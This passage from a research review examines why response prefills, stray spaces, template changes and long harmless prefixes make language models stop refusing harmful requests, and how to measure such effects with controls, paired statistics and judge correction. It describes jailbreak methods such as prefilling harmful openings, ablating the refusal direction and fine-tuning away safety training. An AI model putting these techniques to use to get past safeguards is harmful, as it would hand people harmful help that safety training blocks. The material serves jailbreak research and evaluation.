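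D_k = Σ_v P_chat(v | x, y_1, …, y_(k−1)) · log [P_chat(v | x, y_1, …, y_(k−1)) / P_base(v | x, y_1, …, y_(k−1))]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and D_k is zero when the two predictions are identical. In both model families, D_k was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model predicted its next words much as the base model did.

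The same researchers then swapped the openings. Asked directly, the Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. When the answer began with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%, so five words made a model with no safety training look almost as safe as a chat model. In the other direction, they started Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers with the first tokens of a harmful one:

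| Harmful tokens supplied | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% |
| 10 | 51.5% |
| 20 | 56.1% |
| 40 | 57.0% |

Without an opening, the chat model's rate was zero. The first five tokens of the opening accounted for most of the rise, and the rate then levelled off not far below the base model's 68.6%. The remaining gap suggests that safety training has a small influence later in the answer.

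Fine-tuning can also quickly undo safety training. After six updates on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9%, and its predictions changed most at the first few tokens. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues also describe safety changes as concentrated in early positions.

Qi and colleagues attribute the shallowness of safety training to the training data. People who write example answers don't start with harmful instructions and then refuse, so the model sees no refusals that begin partway through an answer. Reinforcement learning doesn't correct this, because a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening for the reward model to penalise. The shallowness is therefore a result of current training methods rather than a fixed property of language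 models, and *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that changing only how training is staged made the effect of safety training reach deeper into the answer.

Shallow alignment explains why safety depends so much on the first tokens of a response, but not why a prefix such as a space or an essay would change those tokens, since the model still generates them itself in those cases.

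### A direction for refusal

A prefix could change the opening by weakening whatever inside the model leads to a refusal. Researchers look for such a signal in the model's activations. They collect the activations for prompts that the model refuses and for prompts that it answers, and subtract one average from the other:

r = (mean activation over refused prompts) − (mean activation over answered prompts).

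The result is a direction in activation space. To find out whether it affects the model's behaviour or merely accompanies it, they edit the activations while the model runs. With r̂ as the direction scaled to length one and h as an activation, they can remove the direction or add more of it:

h′ = h − (r̂ᵀh) r̂  (removal)

h′ = h + α r̂  (addition, with strength α).

If h were (3, 2) and r̂ were (1, 0), removal would leave (0, 2), changing only the component along r̂. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues applied this method to 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. According to *Minionese* (2026), removing the direction suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applied the same method to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

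Later work has complicated the idea of a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability, and found that they differ. But adding any of them had much the same effect on behaviour, making the model refuse more harmful and harmless requests alike. *Minionese* also describes 2025 research that separated two signals, one at the request itself that indicates harmful content and another at the tokens after the request that leads to a refusal.

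A prefix could therefore work in two ways. It could stop the model from representing the request as harmful, or it could leave that representation in place and weaken its link to a refusal. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, found the latter pattern. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, and took the difference between the average activations for the two groups. They then compared this difference with and without a role-play prompt around the request, using the score

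ρ = ⟨δ, r⟩ / ‖r‖²,

where r is the difference without the role-play and δ the difference with it. A score near one means that the harmful and harmless requests are as distinct along r as before. When the jailbreak worked, the difference stayed strong at the request but shrank at the assistant label, where the answer begins. Adding back the missing part restored refusals, so the change there was at least partly responsible.

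Role-play prompts contain instructions, so this is not direct evidence about spaces or essays. But Chowdhury and colleagues also found that a part of the prompt that had little effect by itself could have a large effect when other parts were present. That may be relevant to the essays that Kim and colleagues combined with a jailbreak instruction.

### The model carries on the text it has

Plain continuation needs no special refusal mechanism, only the tendency to continue text consistently that a model learns in pretraining.

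Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that this tendency is also why alignment is shallow. They gave the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer, and recorded the probability the models assigned to each token in these responses. For both kinds of response, the probability rose sharply after the first few tokens and then stayed high.

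Training on a token that the model already predicts well changes the model little. With the usual loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token, the gradient on that token's logit has magnitude 1 − p. If the first word of a refusal has a probability of 0.05, the magnitude is 0.95. For a later word with a probability of 0.99, it is 0.01. Training therefore mostly changes how a refusal starts, and the base model's existing predictions supply the rest. Lyu and colleagues' proof assumes that later tokens are nearly certain, but the probabilities they measured were closer to 0.5. The gradient's magnitude is then still 0.5, so the real effect must be weaker than the proof implies.

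On this account, shallow alignment and plain continuation are parts of the same explanation. Safety training changes the opening of a response, and the rest depends on what the base model learned.

Base models can also be very sensitive to the exact form of an answer's opening. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, tested the base model Olmo-3-7B on XSTest, which contains 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones with similar wording. They began the answers with "Okay" in two versions that differed only in punctuation and spacing. On the unsafe requests, 42.4% of the answers were harmful with one version and 0.2% with the other. In their examples, the model reasoned about the request before answering when given the safer version, but went straight into instructions when given the other. With an apologetic opening, the model refused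 both unsafe and safe requests.

The researchers traced similar effects in mathematics to the training data, where "Okay" opened 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in one stage. They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout that data and retrained the model. When its answers began with "Chicken", the retrained model solved 37.2% of the problems in a mathematics test, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited data. When they instead edited the data so that "Okay" introduced questions, answers that began with "Okay" usually continued with a new question, and accuracy fell to 0.2%. The effect of an opening can therefore come from the text that followed it in training, regardless of what the word means.

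Wang and colleagues also compared base models with versions trained on mathematics using reinforcement learning, and the predictions differed most at the first two tokens. Safety training is therefore not the only kind of training whose effects are concentrated at the start.

Their evidence is weaker for refusals than for mathematics, because they did not edit the training data to create or remove a refusal cue. Instead, they compared activations. Both versions of "Okay" moved the model's activations towards those for reasoning examples, even though one version produced far more harmful answers. They also found no opening that improved Llama-3.1-8B's mathematics, so the strength of these cues depends on the model.

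### A test of the explanations on small models

In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) investigated where a response prefill defeats a refusal. Kwon, an independent researcher, gave four small chat models requests from AdvBench and began their answers with a short phrase of agreement. To check whether the models still represented the requests as harmful, Kwon trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations at the last token before the answer and scores them from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).

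| Model | Refusals without prefill | Refusals with prefill | Average harm score of harmful requests the model answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 3% | 0.975 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98% | 5% | 0.981 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 63% | 0% | 0.958 |
| Phi-3-mini-3.8B | 100% | 0% | 0.907 |

Harmless requests scored between 0.04 and 0.12. The prefill also worked on two larger models, though less completely. Refusals fell from 98% to 24% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 15% on the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-medium.

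The high harm scores are less surprising than they look. In these models, the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it:

h_t = f(x_1, …, x_t).

Kwon points out that the probe reads a token that comes before the prefill, so the score has to be the same with and without it. The finding is still useful because it shows that the models represented these requests as harmful and then answered them anyway. *Any-Depth Alignment* measured activations later in the answer by inserting the assistant label again partway through a harmful answer. The activations at that label still distinguished harmful from harmless content, and did so more clearly the further the answer had gone.

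Kwon found that Qwen2.5-1.5B, when given a weaker opening, refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered the other 29. The model was somewhat more likely to refuse requests with higher harm scores. A full prefill seems to override this harm signal rather than erase it.

#### Restoring the harm signal

Kwon then added the harm direction, found in the same general way as the refusal direction, to the activations of Qwen2.5-1.5B while it continued a prefilled answer. The edits covered the prefill and up to 18 tokens the model generated after it.

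| Where Kwon added the harm direction | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 3% |
| First position only | 9% |
| First half | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| Whole stretch | 41% |

The "first half" was therefore the prefill and about seven more tokens, not half of a full-length answer. The prefill mattered most. When Kwon left it unchanged and edited only the generated tokens, refusals stayed at 3% or less.

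In the main version of the experiment, the harm direction restored 48% of refusals, while random directions of the same strength restored 14% on average. Some random directions reached 60%, so part of the recovery comes from disturbing the prefill.

A different edit worked better. Kwon averaged the model's activations while it was writing ordinary refusals, subtracted the average for prefilled answers, and added the difference to the activations for new prefilled answers. Refusals rose from about zero to 74%, while a random edit of the same size had no effect. This result fits an internal refusal signal and plain continuation equally well. The activations came from refusals already in progress, so they may have carried the information that a refusal had begun, which the model then continued.

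#### The same dependence in a base model

The clearest test between the explanations was to stop the early part of the answer from using the prefill. Kwon zeroed the attention from the first few generated tokens to the prefill and, as a control, removed the same amount of attention from other tokens. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, refusals rose from 3% to 24%, and the share of answers with harmful content fell from 51% to 18%. In the control, refusals were 1% and harmful content was 50%. Cutting the same connection later in the answer had almost no effect.

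Base models, which have had no safety training, also depend on the prefill in this way. In the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the same cut lowered harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. In the 7-billion-parameter base model, the cut lowered it from 68% to 30%, compared with 66% in the control. These results are expected if the model is simply continuing the text, but not if the prefill mainly switches off a refusal mechanism created by safety training.

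Cutting the connection made the compliant continuation less likely in both models. In the chat model, 24% of the lost probability went to refusal words, compared with 3% in the base model. So safety training gave the chat model a tendency to refuse, which the prefill normally suppresses.

The cut cannot affect the first generated token, because the model computes that token directly from the end of the prefill. The experiment therefore tests only what keeps a harmful answer going, not what starts it.

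Kwon also tried harmless openings. When the answer began by agreeing and announcing a poem, the model hardly ever refused, but none of its answers contained harmful instructions, compared with 47% after the ordinary prefill. So to produce harmful instructions, the opening had to both get past the refusal and leave answering the harmful request as the natural way to continue.

#### What failed its controls

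This is one study by one author, and the full set of experiments covers only two models, with 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters. Kwon openly lists the controls, and about a third of the results on that list did not hold up in their original form. Replacing the activations at the start of the answer with those from harmful requests brought back every refusal, but so did using activations from harmless requests, so the edit worked by disrupting the prefill and not by signaling harm. Adding the harm direction everywhere, instead of only in the answer, also made the model refuse many harmless requests. Kwon also withdrew an earlier claim that refusals depend on a feature separate from harm.

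The attention result holds only partly across model sizes. In the 7-billion-parameter chat model, cutting attention to the prefill removed harmful content but did not restore refusals. Kwon counted refusals with a word list, but a separate check of the content agreed with the counts. In a sample of 50 prefilled requests to Qwen2.5-1.5B, 48 answers contained no refusal, and 45 of those were harmful on manual review.

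### Refusals tied to harmless wording

Safety training can also make a model associate refusal with features of a request that are unrelated to harm. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied this as a cause of overrefusal, in which a model declines harmless requests. For example, a model trained to refuse a request for help making a fake testimonial video may associate refusal with making videos or with the phrase "Can you help me".

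In one experiment, GPT-4o removed the harmful intent from training examples but kept the rest of the wording, producing what were called refusal triggers. A version of Llama 3 that had few refusals left refused 3.6% of these triggers. After fine-tuning on a mixture of refusals and harmless examples, it refused 71.4% of them and 45.4% of paraphrases that kept only the general idea. When fine-tuned on refusals alone, it refused every trigger.

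These results show that refusals can depend partly on familiar wording, which makes mismatched generalisation more concrete. But they are about wrongful refusals, so they don't show that a prefix can prevent a justified refusal.

Kwon's work suggests that a request's harmful content usually affects refusal more than alarming words do, such as names of weapons or crimes. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused every AdvBench request in the comparison, with or without such words. SmolLM2, which refuses less reliably, refused 66% of the requests with them and 59% of those without. However, Xue and colleagues studied harmless phrases rather than alarming words, and nobody has yet checked whether removing those phrases from a harmful request makes a model comply.

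### Which explanation fits which prefix

The best-supported explanation for why response prefills work is that the model simply continues the text it is given, and shallow alignment explains why safety training offers so little resistance. Two results from Struppek and colleagues also fit this explanation. Openings that began instructions on the subject worked far better than general agreement, and openings also helped a base model give harmful answers. The tendency to continue is strong but not absolute. gpt-oss-120b usually recovered when the opening was placed in its reasoning, so training can teach a model to do this.

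A space after the assistant label changes the first word of the answer. It can't change how the model represents the request, because it comes after the request. The tokenisation account describes one way this happens, in which a lone space leads the model to start a numbered list. The work on "Okay" and "Chicken" shows more generally how a seemingly empty token can acquire such an effect from training data. Shallow alignment then explains why a different first word can prevent a refusal. Lin and colleagues' experiment with two copies of Vicuna also supports this explanation, since the copy trained with spaces was much less affected.

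The refusal-signal explanation fits changes to the chat template better. The signal is easy to read at the assistant label, and removing the role markers weakened refusals in all three models that Budathoki and colleagues tested. The explanation may also fit end-of-sequence tokens, since Yu and colleagues reported that these tokens shift the model's representation of the request. In both cases, the explanation is plausible but rests on separate findings rather than a direct test.

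The prefill results may not apply to padding and ordinary passages placed before the request. In the formula h_t = f(x_1, …, x_t), such a prefix is among the earlier tokens, so it can change the activations at every word of the request and at the assistant label. Kwon's harm scores stayed the same because the prefill came too late to affect them. If an essay comes before the request, the scores might stay high or fall.

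A drop in the probe's score would also be hard to interpret. Kwon's probe gave AdvBench requests an average score of 0.97, but it gave unsafe requests from XSTest, which are phrased differently, only 0.49. A low score after an essay could mean either that the model no longer represented the request as harmful or that the probe did not work on that kind of input.

The most natural explanation is that these prefixes weaken the model's refusal signal. Zhao and colleagues suggest that long harmless text dilutes this signal, because harmful words make up a smaller share of what the model attends to. But their evidence comes from a model working through a puzzle. Dilution should also weaken refusals in most models once the text is long enough, yet most models hardly changed when Fu and colleagues put harmful requests inside ordinary books. For padding, a simpler possibility is that a long run of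 meaningless tokens disrupts the model in general.

Earlier text can also make refusals more likely. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), a harmless exchange on a related subject lowered compliance with the next request in all nine models tested. The study did not test a harmless exchange on an unrelated subject, which would have been closer to an essay. None of the three explanations predicts whether such a text will make a given model more or less likely to refuse.

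## How can one test whether a harmless prefix bypasses safety training?

None of the explanations predicts how a given essay or run of padding will affect a given model, so one has to measure the effect. The basic test is to send a model the same harmful requests with and without the prefix and compare the attack success rates. Most of the work is in ruling out other causes of a difference, such as chance, extra tries, or a judge that scores gibberish as a helpful answer.

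### Fixing the claim in advance

The claim that harmless text bypasses safety training is too vague to test because it doesn't specify the text, the model, what counts as success or how large a change would matter. A testable version might be that placing an essay from a fixed set of ten before the request in the user's turn raises one model's attack success rate by at least five percentage points, with one try per request. The claim needs a threshold because a test with enough requests can detect a rise too small to matter.

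Writing the claim down first also stops researchers from fitting it to their results. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured how fine-tuning on harmful medical advice changes a model's behaviour on other subjects. A preliminary run covered seven kinds of behaviour. Kaplan kept the two that changed most clearly and wrote new questions for both, because picking the largest changes favours those inflated by chance. On one of the two, the model's score fell by about 18 points in the preliminary run and by 12 with the new questions.

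Someone who tries 20 essays as prefixes and reports the most effective one will probably overstate its effect. They should test it again on requests that weren't used to choose it.

### Choosing the requests

A published set of harmful requests lets others repeat the test and prevents researchers from picking requests that happen to give the result they want. But some published sets contain requests that a model has no reason to refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests from a large comparison of jailbreaks and found one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten others were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activities, but only one clearly did. Without any jailbreak, the models in that comparison answered 31% to 52% of the 160 requests. If a prefix raises such a rate, it might only be making the model more willing to answer harmless questions.

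Even standard sets of harmful requests mix clear cases with doubtful ones. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) combined 876 requests from AdvBench and HarmBench and sent each one 20 times. It called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of the 20 answers received the same label. About 89% of the 112 requests involving copyright were unstable, but none of the 15 about self-harm were. A test of the strong claim should leave out the copyright requests or report them separately.

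Near-duplicates are another problem, because ten versions of the same request about bombs provide little more evidence than one. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a subset of 50 AdvBench requests from which earlier researchers had removed the repeats.

The test also needs harmless requests, with and without the prefix, to check whether the model can still do ordinary work. Hadeliya and colleagues found from such tasks that Grok 4 Fast had broken down under long padding.

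### Control prefixes

Suppose a model refuses less often after a 2,000-word essay. The cause could be the essay's meaning, its vocabulary or just its length. Control prefixes distinguish these causes if they have the same number of tokens as the essay and appear in the same position.

| Control prefix | What it shares with the essay | What it suggests if the essay has a larger effect |
|---|---|---|
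| Random tokens | Length | Real language matters |
| The essay's own words, shuffled | Length and vocabulary | Word order, and so perhaps meaning, matters |
| A coherent passage on another subject | Length and coherence | The essay's subject or style matters |

If all three controls weaken refusals as much as the essay does, length alone can explain the result. The test should also use several examples of each kind of text, because a single essay or shuffle may be unusual.

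A control can considerably change how one interprets a result. Kaplan found that a model fine-tuned partly on harmful medical advice gave mostly normal answers to other questions if it reasoned first. When Kaplan replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of meaningless filler, the filler hid roughly half as much of the change in behavior from fine-tuning as real reasoning did. That estimate is uncertain, but it suggests that part of the effect came from having any text before the answer, rather than from the content of the reasoning.

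Two more runs check the test itself. In a null test, the researcher runs the same condition twice, so any difference must be noise. Kaplan did this for 40 combinations of model and settings. On one set of questions, the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, as expected by chance. A positive control is a change that should certainly have an effect. Kaplan used fine-tuning on harmful advice. In a test of prefixes on an open-weight model, the positive control could be a response prefill of a type already known to work. If the test doesn't detect the prefill's effect, then finding no effect from an essay is only weak evidence that the essay has none.

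### Recording the settings

A stray space at the end of a chat template can cause an effect by itself, so a report of the result needs to include the exact input. The safest record is the complete sequence of tokens that the model received. On a hosted service, the provider adds the template, so researchers can record only the messages they sent.

Larsen's record is a good example of how to report the other details. It lists the software versions, the type of GPU, the batch size, the temperatures and random seeds, and the limit of 512 tokens per answer. It also states that there was no system prompt and that each model used its default chat template. Separate entries cover the judge, including its temperature, which Larsen left at the service's default. Nguyen and colleagues would add the tokeniser version, the numerical precision, and any failed calls and retries.

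If a model can reason before it answers, the result can depend on whether reasoning is on. When harmful advice made up 75% of the fine-tuning data, Kaplan's Qwen3.5-9B scored 1.2 points lower on one set of questions with reasoning on, which was within the noise. With reasoning off, it scored 30.4 points lower. A prefix might also have an effect in only one mode, so a test should cover both.

Researchers should also run all the conditions together, in mixed order. Kaplan saw the scores of an unmodified model differ by up to three points between server instances. A provider can also update a hosted model without changing its name. If the baseline runs in March and the prefix condition in May, a server difference or a model update could look like an effect of the prefix.

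### How much refusals vary by chance

A model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. In a study first posted in December 2025 and revised in October 2026, Larsen measured how often this happens in four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request at four temperatures, using five random seeds (numbers that initialize the software's random choices) at each temperature. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The table gives the share of requests that received more than one label across the five seeds.

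| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to only 17.6% of the requests at temperature 0, although the software always picks the most likely token at that setting and the seed should make no difference. Small rounding differences in the graphics processor probably caused the variation. Claude, the judge, also assigned mixed labels to nine of the 154 requests to which Qwen 2.5 had given five identical answers, so the judge accounts for at least nine of the model's 81 changes at temperature 0.

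Across all temperatures, an average of 24.9% of requests changed label at least once, but many of these changes were only between refusal and partial help. With only two labels, the figure fell to 11.4% if partial help counted as refusal and 17.8% if it counted as compliance.

This variation makes isolated examples very weak evidence. Someone who sends each of 100 requests twice, first alone and then after an essay, will probably find a few that the model refused the first time and answered the second, even if the essay had no effect. In that case, about as many should change from answered to refused, but people are less likely to notice or post those.

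Repeating each request makes the results more reliable, and higher temperatures require more repeats. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer at temperature 0 had the same label as the majority of five answers for 98.7% of requests. At temperature 1, agreement fell to 90.3%, and taking the majority of three answers raised it only to 94.8%.

### More requests or more repeats?

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of uncertainty. Prediction noise comes from a model's different answers to the same question. Data noise comes from having used one set of questions instead of another equally good one. If A(x, ε) is the score on question x with random seed ε, the total variance is

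Var(A) = Var_x(E_ε[A]) + E_x(Var_ε[A]),

where the first term is the data noise and the second the prediction noise. Averaging repeated answers reduces only the second. Twenty requests sent a thousand times each are still only twenty requests, and they may not be typical of others.

Using the same requests in both conditions reduces the data noise. If A and B are the scores with and without the prefix, the variance of their difference is

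Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

The covariance is positive when the same requests are hard to refuse in both conditions, so it lowers the variance. Wang illustrates the gain with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If two models each solve about half of them, their scores must differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant when the results are not paired by problem. Pairing them lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. The same arithmetic applies when comparing prefixes instead of models.

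### A worked example with 100 paired requests

Suppose a researcher sends 100 requests once without a prefix and once with it, and gets these invented results:

| | Refused with the prefix | Answered with the prefix |
|---|---|---|
| **Refused without it** | 58 | 12 |
| **Answered without it** | 3 | 27 |

The attack success rate rises from 30% to 39%. The 85 requests with the same outcome both times say nothing about the direction of the effect, so the test uses only the 15 that changed. If the prefix did nothing, each of these would be equally likely to change in either direction, like the toss of a coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 is then

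p = 2 × [C(15,0) + C(15,1) + C(15,2) + C(15,3)] / 2¹⁵ = 2 × 576 / 32,768 ≈ 0.035,

where C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the 15 requests. This is the exact two-sided McNemar test. An ordinary comparison of 30% with 39% in two separate groups of 100 would give a p-value of about 0.18, so the pairing makes the difference between a significant result and an insignificant one.

A p-value does not measure the size of the effect. The net rise is nine points, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 16.4. This is fair evidence that the prefix has some effect, but it would not be fair evidence that the effect reaches a threshold of five points set in advance.

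A p-value of 0.035 would also be weaker evidence if the researcher had tested several models. The Holm correction compares the smallest of *n* p-values with 0.05/n, the next smallest with 0.05/(n − 1), and so on. With five models, the smallest p-value would have to be below 0.01, so 0.035 would not pass.

The McNemar test requires one outcome per request in each condition. With ten answers per request, a researcher can instead calculate the share of harmful answers for each request and compare those shares between conditions. To get a confidence interval, the researcher repeatedly draws requests at random, with all their answers, and recalculates the difference. Kaplan used this method for questions that each had six paraphrases. Treating 100 requests with ten answers each as 1,000 independent results would make the estimate look more certain than it is.

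### How extra tries inflate success

A prefix can also appear to work because it got more chances. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each try has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 115 independent tries is 1 − 0.98¹¹⁵, or about 90%. Comparing 115 prefixes with a single unprefixed request would therefore show a rise from 2% to 90% even if no prefix had any effect, which is why Struppek and colleagues also gave their baseline 115 tries.

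The formula applies to a single request, and using it with an average success rate can mislead. Suppose half the requests have a success rate of 4% per try and the other half can never succeed. The average is still 2%, but after 115 tries only about half the requests will have succeeded, not 90%. Real requests differ in this way. Larsen saw at least one compliant answer for 454 of about 3,500 combinations of model and request. For half of those 454, the expected number of tries before the first compliant answer was two or fewer. The only reliable baseline is to send the unchanged requests the same number of times.

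In January 2026, Chouldechova and colleagues showed how often published comparisons ignore this. Huang and colleagues had reported that their attack, which varied the decoding settings, had an 89% success rate on Llama-2-13B, compared with 31% for GCG, the suffix search. But the 89% came from choosing the best of 392 answers to each request (eight at each of 49 settings), while GCG had one answer per request. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one.

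They then repeated much of the experiment on two Llama-2 models. The success rate for a single answer stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures. The rate for the best of 49 answers rose with temperature, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. In another test, they sent 160 unchanged requests to Llama-2-7B 50 times each at temperature 2, and 83% succeeded at least once. In a published comparison of 17 jailbreaks, with about 50 tries each, the best one had scored 88% on this model. The judges were not identical, so the five-point difference means little, but most of the other jailbreaks had scored below 60%.

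The number of tries each attack gets, and how those tries are arranged, can reverse which attack ranks higher. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on Vicuna-7B, one that wraps the request in layers of fiction and one that rewords it repeatedly. The fiction attack succeeded 32% of the time with one answer, and the rewording attack 64% with up to 25. When each was allowed at most five answers, the fiction attack succeeded 66% of the time and the rewording attack 16%. In the second comparison, the rewording attack also ran one search instead of five separate ones, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

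### When the judge makes mistakes

Everything so far assumes that the judge is right. Let *a* be the true success rate, TPR (the true-positive rate) the share of harmful answers that the judge labels as harmful, and FPR (the false-positive rate) the share of harmless answers that it wrongly labels as harmful. The measured rate is then, on average,

m = a × TPR + (1 − a) × FPR.

Suppose the model never gives a harmful answer, so *a* is zero with and without the prefix. The measured rate is then the false-positive rate. If this is 3% without the prefix and 15% with it, the test will show a rise of 12 percentage points even though *a* has not changed. Testing more requests will make this false result more precise but will not correct it.

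A prefix can easily have this effect if the judge is a word list, which counts gibberish as harmful.

Nguyen and colleagues reported an extreme case of disagreement between judges in October 2026. They tested eight attacks on Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B with three judges: a word list, a fine-tuned classifier, and Qwen3-30B following the scoring instructions of StrongREJECT, a benchmark that checks whether an answer is useful. One attack translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong. It succeeded in 96.0% of cases according to the word list, 62.7% according to the classifier and 2.7% according to Qwen3-30B. When the researchers read 50 of Vicuna's answers, 31 were translations of the request back into English. The classifier was stricter than Qwen3-30B on another attack, which uses layers of fiction. It found no successes, while Qwen3-30B found 37.3%. Nguyen and colleagues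 had not checked Qwen3-30B against human labels in this setting, so its figures may also be wrong.

#### Mistakes add up over many tries

False positives accumulate over repeated tries, just as real successes do. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers will flag at least one of 50 such answers about 39.5% of the time, if its mistakes are independent. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unchanged requests to Llama-2-7B 100 times each at temperature 0.8, the default of a popular program for running models. The word list found at least one success for every request, the classifier for 80% of them, and Qwen3-30B for 50%, while an informal reading of the answers suggested about 42%. With a single answer per request, all three judges had found no successes. The extra tries probably did produce some real safety failures, but half of those found by the word list may have been false positives.

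*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automatic judges with 6,642 human labels on answers from four open-weight models. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. The sample makes them look worse than they would in ordinary use, because it contained only answers that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful and left out plain refusals, which are easy to classify. But flagged answers determine an attack success rate. In one comparison, an attack that used thousands of randomly altered versions of each request had the highest measured rate, but the lowest once the researchers corrected for false positives. They recommend collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. Using several judges helped less, because they were sometimes almost unanimously wrong.

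#### Different judges, different ideas of harm

Some disagreements between judges are about what counts as harm, and neither judge is necessarily wrong. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, November 2026) reviewed 76 papers on testing models for harmful behaviour. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the rest took a definition from earlier work or left it to the judge.

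The same researchers then ran eight judges on identical answers from Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. One researcher labelled 1,040 answers to the GCG attack by hand, using a written rule. An answer about weapons or hacking counted as harmful if it gave steps towards the goal, even if they would not work. Fake news counted only if it could plausibly cause harm, so an obvious joke did not. By this rule, 48 answers were harmful. The rates below are calculated from the judges' missed successes and false alarms.

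| Judge | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | 85% | 2.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 2.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 56% | 0.6% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 27% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with stated criteria | 81% | 0.8% |

Even a low false-positive rate matters when harmful answers are rare. Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged only 2% of the harmless answers, but these made up 20 of the 65 answers it flagged.

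The judges also made different kinds of mistakes on the two models. OpenAI Moderation gave Llama-3 a higher success rate than Llama-2 (7.7% vs. 3.5%), largely because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. The HarmBench classifier gave Llama-3 a lower rate (1.9% vs. 4.4%), mostly because it missed fake news and fake reviews from Llama-3. The human labels showed hardly any difference (5.0% vs. 4.2%). The success rate also depended on the cutoff. When GPT-4o scored answers from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or more counted as successes and 1.3% if only a 5 did.

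Large differences remained large whichever judge was used. When Wan and colleagues compared GCG with an attack that removes the refusal direction from the model's activations, the second attack's success rate was 58 to 91 points higher under every judge. So if a prefix raises the measured success rate from near zero to 90%, a reasonable judge's mistakes are unlikely to explain the whole rise, though they could explain a rise of five or ten points.

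A single annotator assigned all these labels and found some claims hard to check, such as those about the history of an unfamiliar country. The hand labels are therefore better seen as one clearly stated standard than as the correct one.

#### Checking and correcting the judge

A judge can have the same overall accuracy in two conditions and still create a false difference between them. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half the answers from each of two systems are harmful and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. If the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on one system, and 76% and 16% on the other, the measured rates of harmful answers are 60% and 46%. The remedy is to check the judge separately in each condition. In a test of prefixes, people should label a random sample of answers given with the prefix, without it and with each control. The sample should include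 answers that the judge called safe, so that it can reveal harmful answers that the judge missed. The labellers should not know which condition an answer came from.

With these labels, a researcher can solve the formula for the true rate:

a = (m − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends an equivalent correction, based on a 1978 method. In the invented example, the corrected rate with the prefix is (15% − 15%) / (TPR − 15%), which correctly gives zero. The correction works only if the researcher uses each condition's own error rates. Using the 3% false-positive rate and a TPR of 90% for both conditions would increase the false effect from 12 points to almost 14.

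The correction also becomes unreliable when the judge is poor, because it divides by TPR − FPR, which is then small. An error of one percentage point in the estimated FPR shifts a low corrected rate by a little over one point if the difference is 0.8, but by about five points if it is 0.2. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) found that corrected estimates can degrade sharply as judges get worse, both for single rates and for comparisons between models. If the judge is weak, it is better to find another or have people label all the answers.

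### When the test finds no effect

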